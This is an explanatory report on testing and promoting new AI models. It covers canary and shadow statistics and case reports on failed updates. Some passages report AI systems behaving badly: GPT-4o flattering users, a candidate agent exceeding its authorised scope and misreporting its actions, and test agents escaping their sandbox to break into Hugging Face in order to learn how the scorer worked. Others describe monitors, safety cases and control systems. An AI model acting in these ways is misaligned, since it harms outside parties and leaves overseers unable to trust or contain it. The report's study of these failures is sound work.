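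These figures cover changes of every kind, including the look of a page, so a model that has already won offline may have better odds. How far to trust a win still depends on how often such changes succeed. Kohavi calculates that if only one idea in 500 worked, a statistically significant result would be right 3.1 percent of the time. At a success rate of 15 percent, the same calculation gives about 74 percent.

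Very large gains deserve the most suspicion. Kohavi treats the effects of Bing's experiments on sessions per user as having a standard deviation of 0.25 percent. A measured gain of 2 percent would be eight standard deviations above zero, and a logging fault is a more likely cause than a real improvement, so The Infinity Machine holds very large gains for inspection.

### What a shadow run can show

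A shadow run shows the operator whether the candidate crashes on real requests, how long it takes and how often it disagrees with the incumbent. It also corrects some faults of stored test data. *Online Adaptive Metrics for Model Evaluation on Non-representative Offline Test Data* (Piovano, Le and colleagues) attributes these faults to biased sampling, ageing data and sudden changes in conditions.

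A model's outputs can reveal that it is broken before anyone knows the right answers. Mavridis and colleagues plot a histogram of a classifier's scores, which ideally has one peak near 0 and one near 1. A single peak in the middle suggests the model can't separate the two classes, and an extreme spike may mean an input has the wrong scale. The method needs few predictions, but a histogram with the ideal shape doesn't prove the model is good.

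Booking.com also uses hidden predictions to measure the effect of a slower page. One group of visitors gets the ordinary page. For a second group, the new model makes a prediction that the page doesn't use, and a third group sees the result of the prediction. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the delay, and the difference between the last two is the value of the new output. In one experiment, making pages about 30 percent slower reduced conversion by about 0.5 percent.

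A shadow run can't show what the candidate's actions would have caused. If the incumbent asks a customer which browser she uses and the candidate would have asked for a screenshot, the company doesn't learn how she would have responded to the candidate. The rest of the live conversation follows from the incumbent's question.

This is a serious limitation for agents because they take many steps. If two coding agents choose the same action 90 percent of the time, independently at each step, about 35 percent of ten-step repairs and 12 percent of twenty-step repairs will stay on the same path to the end. After the first difference, the operator has to stop the comparison or simulate the replies, as OpenAI does. The operator also has to block the candidate's emails, payments and file changes, which are the actions most likely to do harm.

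Some effects appear only when many people use the candidate. In a shadow run, the candidate might recommend the same excellent hotel room for 500 visitors. Each recommendation would look good on its own, but only one visitor could book the room.

### How much a small release can rule out

Unlike a shadow run, a canary release lets the candidate act. If a fault occurs independently in a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is:

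1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 1 in 10,000 requests, the company has a 63 percent chance of seeing it at least once in 10,000 requests and a 95 percent chance in 30,000. These figures assume that monitoring catches every failure. If it catches only half, the company needs 60,000 requests for a 95 percent chance.

Detecting an increase in an existing fault takes more requests than detecting a new fault. Suppose the incumbent fails on 1 request in 10,000 and the candidate fails on 2 in 10,000. In a canary of 100,000 requests, the expected number of failures would be 10 at the incumbent's rate and 20 at the candidate's. An alarm set at 16 failures would catch the candidate 84 percent of the time, and would go off 5 percent of the time for a candidate no worse than the incumbent.

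The next table shows a staged release for a service with a million requests a day. For each stage, it lists the highest failure rate consistent with no observed failures, calculated with the rule of three.

| Stage | Requests | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures this rate would cause in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of traffic for 1 day | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 30 |
| 5% of traffic for 2 days | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30 |
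| 25% of traffic for 4 days | 1,000,000 | 1 in 330,000 | 30 in the first 10 days of full use |

The last column is always 30 because each stage is ten times larger than the one before. If the next stage is g times larger, it could still have up to about 3g failures even when the current stage has had none. The company can therefore choose the size of the next stage based on how severe a failure would be. Thirty badly formatted messages may be acceptable, in which case it can widen access tenfold. If it could tolerate only six failures, it should at most double the number of requests. If even one failure would be a disaster, a canary with no failures isn't enough to justify going further, whatever its size, and the company needs other protection, such as removing the candidate's permission to delete files.

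Some failures take days to surface. If customers usually notice a deleted file after three days, only requests from the first day of the four-day stage have had time to reveal that failure by the end of the stage. The company then has 250,000 informative requests instead of a million, so the highest failure rate it can't rule out is four times as large. A one-day stage also misses whatever happens only at weekends or when customers close their books at the end of the month.

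Requests from the same customer aren't independent. Suppose an unusual setting causes a fault in every request from 1 customer in 1,000. If all 10,000 requests in a canary come from 50 customers, the chance of including an affected customer is only about 5 percent. Spreading the canary over more customers would help more than adding requests from the same ones.

A small canary release can detect a serious fault but usually can't show that the candidate is better. According to *Transforming Location Retrieval at Airbnb* (2024), Airbnb gives a new search model all its traffic only after a significant rise in the number of guests who book and don't cancel. The company considers even a 0.2 percent improvement very important. If 5 percent of visitors normally book, the standard calculation gives about 75 million visitors in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that improvement.

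Booking.com reduces the traffic a test needs by counting only visitors for whom the two models would act differently. If the models disagree for 5 percent of visitors, the test needs about one-twentieth as much total traffic, because the other 95 percent would only add noise. The company has to run both models on every visitor to find out which ones to count.

### Guardrails and delayed harms

A *guardrail measure* is one that must not get much worse, however much the main measure improves. Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing doesn't judge changes by revenue alone, because covering the page with advertisements would raise revenue but drive people away. Bing weighs revenue against measures of user experience, including how often people come back. For the coding agent, the main measure might be accepted repairs, with guardrails for deleted files, cost, and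 repairs customers later reverse.

In Kohavi, Tang and Xu's example from Bing, revenue rose dramatically and user experience "did not significantly degrade". That result is reassuring because Bing's experiments are large enough to detect small changes. A canary release to 1,000 users could miss such changes, so its guardrail would need a non-inferiority test.

Bing relies on automatic alerts instead of heavy testing before release, because so many experiments run at once that users see millions of different versions of the site. *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* reports frequent false alarms, but also that the experiments caught many harmful features that had initially excited senior staff. The approach suits a search page, where an hour of faults does limited damage, much better than an agent with access to customers' databases, which could delete data before an alert arrives.

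Some harms appear too late to trigger an alert during the test. Booking.com can't check a prediction about whether a guest will leave a review until after the stay, which may be weeks away. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to estimate accuracy in the meantime from the model's own confidence. If a model is 90 percent confident in each of 1,000 predictions, the estimate is that 900 are correct. But this works only if the model's confidence matches its real accuracy, and a company doesn't yet know whether that is true of a new candidate.

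People may also like a change at first and suffer from it later. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 even though early users had seemed to like it. A company can look for delayed effects by keeping a small random group of users on the old model for some months after adopting the new one, provided the old model is still safe to use.

A model that succeeds in an experiment can still fail later when something around it changes. Booking.com had a model that recommended departure airports and had proven beneficial in live use. Then one of its data sources failed, and the model began recommending the most popular airport to everyone. According to *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025), three teams shared responsibility for the model and its data, and gaps in ownership and monitoring delayed the discovery.

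### New errors inside a better average

In the coding-agent comparison, the candidate solved 30 more bug reports overall but failed on 85 (about 7 percent) of the 1,200 that the incumbent had solved. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call such cases *negative flips*. Booking.com's example of models with 80 and 90 percent accuracy also contains them. If the better model corrects all of the old model's errors, it gets wrong one in eight of the cases the old model got right.

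New errors can do more harm than old ones because people have learned to work around the old ones. Suppose the approved model writes 1,000 patches a month and 100 are bad, all of them in database code. The engineers know this and check every database patch, so no bad patch reaches a customer. The new model writes 60 bad patches out of 1,000, with 20 in database code and 40 in payment code. If the engineers still check only database patches, 40 bad patches will reach customers, even though the agent's accuracy has risen from 90 to 94 percent.

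Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the person and the AI perform worse as a team. They measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right. For the coding agents, compatibility is 1,115 out of 1,200, or 93 percent.

Both papers propose training methods that discourage new errors. Yan and colleagues give extra weight to examples that the old model got right, and Bansal and colleagues add a penalty for each new error. A strong penalty can reduce accuracy somewhat, because it keeps the new model's behavior close to the old one's.

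Before promoting a new model, the company can at least count new errors separately from the net gain and have someone examine the serious ones. Some new errors will be noise, since an agent that behaves partly at random will fail on a few tasks it solved the day before. Running the approved model twice on the same tasks shows how many such errors to expect when the model hasn't changed. If the company promotes the new model despite its new errors, it should tell the engineers where they are so that they can change what they check.

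### Why random assignment is stronger evidence

Other things change around the time a new model is adopted, so comparing the month before with the month after is the easiest way to judge the model but can mislead. Mavridis and colleagues describe thousands of experiments running at once on Booking.com, a few of which become permanent features every day. A new model introduced just before the summer holidays would probably appear to increase bookings even if it had no effect. Companies also tend to replace a model after a bad month, and the next month would often have been better without the change.

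Random assignment avoids these problems because both models face the same season, the same website and, on average, the same customers. It is less reliable in markets with limited supply. *A Bias Correction Approach for Interference in Ranking* points out that the usual analysis assumes one group's treatment doesn't affect another's results. If the new model helps its users book the best rooms first, the other group is left with worse ones, so the new model looks better than it would if everyone used it. A company can reduce this effect by assigning whole cities instead of individual visitors, but it then has far fewer independent units to compare.

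Random assignment is also wrong for some decisions. Booking.com gives vacation rentals a quality rating, and *Mining the Stars* (2021) explains that the company couldn't change a property's rating just for an experiment. The company compared the rating algorithms offline and used live experiments to test whether the ratings helped guests and property managers. In medicine or lending, a company would need a good reason to believe that neither model was clearly worse before assigning people to them at random.

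Sometimes the results would come too late, as with loan defaults or fatal crashes. If the incumbent has a known security hole, leaving half the customers exposed for a month to get a clean measurement would also be hard to defend. The company should replace the incumbent for everyone as soon as the candidate passes its safety checks, and accept that a before-and-after comparison will be the only evidence of whether the new model works better.

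## Case reports of updates and test environments that failed

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update had done well in stored tests and in a small live trial. Four days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested and approved the update. OpenAI tested many small changes to the training process separately, combined them into one model, and evaluated the result on mathematics, coding, conversation and safety. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". In the live trial, a small number of users tried the update while OpenAI recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

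The model generally did well on the stored tests, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had no release test for it. It weighed the testers' unease against the good test and trial results and released the update.

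OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

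In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed the harm to combining changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that earned a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This also helps explain why the live trial missed the problem. The trial counted thumbs-up ratings, so it partly relied on the same measure that training had just pushed up. A larger trial wouldn't have helped, because approval had become a worse guide to quality, as the proxy scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

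OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was qualitative. That rule would probably have stopped this update. It may also delay good updates, but OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have doubts about updates that turn out well. When testers have doubts, a company could instead write a new test and run it on both models before deciding.

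### Faults around the model at Anthropic

A model can get worse for its users without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the servers and software that ran Claude in August and September 2025. Anthropic normally checks changes to these systems with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but these did not reveal the faults.

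The first fault began on 5 August and sent 0.8 percent of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16 percent of requests in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a far worse experience than average.

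The other two faults began with updates in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other began when Anthropic tried to fix a precision problem in how Claude selects words and removed an old workaround it thought it no longer needed. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. Anthropic fixed or rolled back all three changes between 2 and 18 September.

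A benchmark can easily miss a fault that affects so few requests. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong server and half of those answers fail as a result, the score on 2,000 live requests falls by 0.4 points, which is less than the standard error of about 0.7 points in the coding-agent comparison. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which would make the drop smaller. A benchmark run on a correctly configured test server would show no drop.

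Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and committed to running them continuously on the live system.

Seven months later, Anthropic published a second post-mortem, about the software around its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes from March and April 2026.

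| Change | What the tests found | What users experienced | Dates in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | Slightly worse answers, much less delay on most tasks | An agent that seemed less intelligent | 4 March to 7 April |
| Deleting old reasoning once, when a session had been idle for over an hour | No fault | Deletion on every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March to 10 April |
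| A limit on the length of the agent's messages | No loss in several weeks of testing | Worse code | 16 to 20 April |

In the first case, the tests correctly showed a loss of quality. Anthropic judged that the extra speed was worth it, but its customers disagreed. More test tasks wouldn't have shown how much quality customers would give up for speed.

The second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use exactly the version that customers get. It also had two of its models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug is little evidence of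 how many others Opus 4.7 would find, or how many false alarms it would raise.

Anthropic discovered the third problem when it removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop. A wider set produces more false alarms, but this drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Deleting one instruction also had almost no downside, so Anthropic had good reason to reverse the change immediately. It now intends to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes these instructions.

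### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo also released software on 20 August 2025 that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The change interacted badly with an older feature that kept the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

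This explanation comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator. The report doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed. A test of the predictions alone could have shown an improvement, because the fault was in how the older feature used them.

The first known case of illegal school bus passing occurred on 22 September, about a week after Waymo widely deployed the release. In October, NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing an increase in such events. Waymo reported that its fix had passed validation and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, but no collisions. In December it announced a recall. It said the fix was sufficient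 and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

The fault was rare per mile driven. In October, NHTSA said Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November came from roughly 14 million miles, or one for every 1.2 million. A canary release of 100,000 miles would have had about an 8 percent chance of producing a citation. But cars drive most of their miles nowhere near a stopped school bus, so a simulated test consisting only of such encounters could find the fault much faster.

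The fix was also a candidate for testing, and violations continued after Waymo installed it. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November with reassurances about its updates. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the fix.

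That can't explain a case from the following January. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus. A test that ran the software alone, or supplied it with correct answers, would have missed this failure.

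In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after Waymo finished installing it. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence, because the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it. The later incidents may also have several causes, so the fix may have corrected the original fault and left others.

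### A candidate that OpenAI stopped

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In internal tests, the new model showed less "laziness", OpenAI's word for giving up or taking shortcuts when a task gets hard. But according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor in one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of whether it reported its actions accurately. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe.

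On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it told users about its work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to find the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model.

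A gate that combined everything into one score might have promoted a model like this. Suppose a new coding agent completes 66 percent of repairs, compared with 60 percent for the approved agent, but exceeds its permissions in 3 percent of jobs, compared with 1 percent. If the gate subtracts the violation rate from the repair rate, the new agent wins by 4 points. If it counts each violation as heavily as three repairs, they tie.

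With a heavier penalty, an agent needs more repairs to offset each violation, but it can still offset them. Even if one violation cancelled ten repairs, an agent could make up for the extra 2 percent by completing a little over 20 percent more jobs. The harm may also fall on someone who doesn't benefit. The customer gets the extra repairs, while the agent may have entered an outside company's systems. Violations therefore need a separate guardrail that no number of repairs can offset.

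The two measures may also be hard to separate in practice. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described "a trade-off" between staying within scope and pushing on through difficulties. An agent that gives up early has fewer opportunities to exceed its permissions. If an agent breaks a rule on 1 step in 1,000, it will do so in about 1 percent of ten-step jobs and 3 percent of thirty-step jobs. The gate should count violations per job, since those are what people have to deal with. But the developer could use the rate per step to tell whether the new agent had become less careful or was only working for longer.

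The guardrail also needs a margin for random variation. Matching the approved model isn't enough if that model's record is unacceptable. Jain's statement gives no scores or thresholds, so outsiders can't tell how far short GPT-6.1 Astra fell. OpenAI made the decision during a public controversy over its agents' conduct and might have decided differently without it.

Cancelling a public release doesn't stop the developer from running the model internally. ITPro points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra, and that most of that year's incidents involving OpenAI's agents happened during internal evaluations, with no customers involved.

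### Candidates that got out of the test

The worst of these incidents occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered its agents' probable role only on 20 July.

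OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During the pause, it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour at every stage of training. The extra monitoring increased computing overhead during development by 20 percent, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

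Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that there were three such organisations, accessed in misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The people who set up the tests had mistakenly left real organisations within reach. ITPro traces misconfigurations behind incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to a single testing firm, Irregular. If that is right, the incidents show that one supplier's errors can affect several developers at once, but they are not independent evidence that such mistakes are common.

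Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

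OpenAI's new protections failed on 20 September. A research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) was supposed to have no internet access, but it got past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the training run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

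OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. It resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. OpenAI later said that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had decided to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

Detection time had fallen since July from about a week to 15 minutes, but the response was still slow. In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the system checks each request for output and refuses all requests if the checking service fails. Any research job that uses agents also needs an approved *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument about the risks.

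The 35 seconds start only after a person or program decides to stop the job. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the monitoring model can give the command itself. If it had done so in September, the run would have ended after about 16 minutes instead of more than two hours. But automatic stops will interrupt some harmless jobs, and no stop can recall data that a model has already sent.

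OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face breach that sandboxing alone can't contain a highly capable model. OpenAI now uses several layers of isolation and treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out.

These breaches show that in any promotion gate, the sandbox has to contain the candidate before it has been scored, when the operator knows least about what it can do. The approved model's record of staying in the sandbox is weak evidence that a more capable candidate will stay there too. The operator therefore has to make the isolation strong enough for the worst the candidate might plausibly attempt, and can give it few tools at first and add more as evidence accumulates. A breach can also invalidate the test if the candidate learns how the scorer works.

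### What case reports can establish

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure is possible. It can also show where the failure arose, though the evidence for that is usually the developer's own account. Anthropic reproduced its compiler fault in a small program, which is strong evidence for the diagnosis, but it could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there only as a precaution. OpenAI called its account of the GPT-4o update an early assessment. Another check on a diagnosis is whether the failures stop after the repair, which the regulator was still investigating in Waymo's case a year later.

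Case reports can't show how often gates fail, because nobody knows how many decisions they were drawn from. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. If the April update was one of them and the other four were sound, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 72 percent. The only basis for assuming the other four were sound is that nobody has reported otherwise.

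Large counts of incidents have the same weakness. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI was investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A reader can't turn that figure into a rate without knowing what counted as an incident and how many runs OpenAI had examined.

The failures that become public are also an unrepresentative sample, partly because some failures are easier to notice than others. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started flattering them, and the bus in the January incident carried cameras to record passing vehicles. An update that made a model worse at sorting insurance claims might go unnoticed for years. Correct rejections are even harder to find because companies seldom announce that they have discarded a candidate. GPT-6.1 Astra made the news partly because OpenAI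 had already planned its release. Companies that publish post-mortems are also overrepresented. Two detailed ones from Anthropic are included here, but a competitor that had the same faults and published none would be missing.

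## What laboratories and regulators require before a new model is used

The companies in these cases mostly designed their own checks. Some laboratories now publish their rules, and public bodies have written others for medicine, road transport and telecoms. These rules differ in what a new model is compared with, who sets the pass mark, who checks the result, and what happens if the model performs badly.

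### A fixed bar or a contest with the old model

Written safety rules tend to set an *absolute bar*, a level of risk that no model may exceed. They seldom require a new model to be safer than the one it replaces. The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose a company allows a coding agent to exceed its permissions in at most 5 out of 1,000 jobs. If the approved agent does so in 8 jobs and the candidate in 6, the candidate fails although it is better. If the approved agent does so in 1 job and the candidate in 4, the candidate passes although it is worse.

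OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets an absolute bar. OpenAI commits not to release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model with "Critical" capability, the safeguards must also work during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

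The word "sufficiently" leaves a lot to OpenAI's judgement. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided the overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder. Presumably, the reasoning is that strict safeguards prevent less harm once people can get the same capability elsewhere. But OpenAI would be losing customers to the rival while it judged whether the overall risk had increased.

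*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* describes similarly structured policies at other laboratories in 2025. Internal councils at Google DeepMind reviewed the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic could refer high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

### OpenAI's three stages

Under the process OpenAI published in November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) explains what changes at each stage.

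During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. It tests the isolation by having groups of its strongest models try to reach the internet or break through its boundaries. If monitoring detects that a model has got through, the job stops automatically.

When OpenAI's employees begin using a new model for real work, it leaves isolation and can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before internal use begins, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and its *monitorability*, meaning how easily an observer could detect misconduct. Some tests look for particular failures, such as evading a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI also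 installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

This stage resembles a canary release to employees and can reveal faults that no prepared test covers. It also makes the evaluator harder to protect, because a candidate that can edit the company's source code may be able to access the software that will score it or its successor. Ganesan's division between genome and kernel was meant to prevent this.

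Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, attacks the model with automated tools and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outside testers also examine its most capable models. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release. After release, it searches for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal a pattern that no single conversation would show.

### Safety cases for training

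A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For the coding agent, the broad claim might be that it can't damage any customer's files during training. That could rest on claims that the training machines have no route to customers' systems, that attackers tried and failed to find one, and that a monitor would stop an attempt. If someone later finds a route, the company knows which part of the argument has failed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries and defines its conclusion as acceptable safety in a given context, which is again an absolute standard.

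OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main guidelines. Developers should:

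- remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment;
- hide the model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training doesn't teach it to disguise its intentions;
- track how often the model recognises a test, and set levels that block further progress;
- attack the sandbox using versions of the model from the training run itself;
- store records of the agents' activity where nobody can alter them;
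- monitor the run live, with alerts that can pause it automatically.

The limit on test recognition could prevent a company from relying on scores distorted by the candidate's awareness of being tested. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no safety case for using the finished model.

### What the outside assessors may examine

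A developer that writes its own safety case has an interest in the conclusion. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe the assessors' tasks.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
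| METR | Misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Chooses its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms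 the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors the same access as employees. thezvi argues that the terms fall well short of that, since the assessors can't read Slack and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* adds that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

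Assessors with access to the training records can look for misconduct that the final test scores would not show. But their announced tasks end in reports, and none gives them the power to block a release. A second Transluce study, planned for early 2027, will examine how test results affect releases and may be the most useful of these tasks for judging OpenAI's promotion decisions.

### Limited first releases

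In 2026, several laboratories began releasing their strongest models to selected users first. In June, OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 Sol at the request of the US administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Altman told employees the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In September, OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations. On 30 September, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

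These releases limit early harm, but they are weaker tests than a random canary. Approved organisations are much less likely than the general public to include someone who wants to attack a hospital's network, so months without misuse among them are weak evidence about misuse after a general release. The releases provide better evidence about ordinary faults, provided the organisations use the model for work similar to the general public's.

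A canary release also needs a rule for when to expand it. Altman reportedly hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely if the limited release went well, but an outsider couldn't check whether that condition had been met.

### Anthropic's pause and its waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced measures that included a pause on general releases (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a pause on new advanced models until safety and security catch up. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* gives the reason as safeguards too weak to prevent misuse. This is also an absolute standard, because a model can be better than the one on sale and still be held back.

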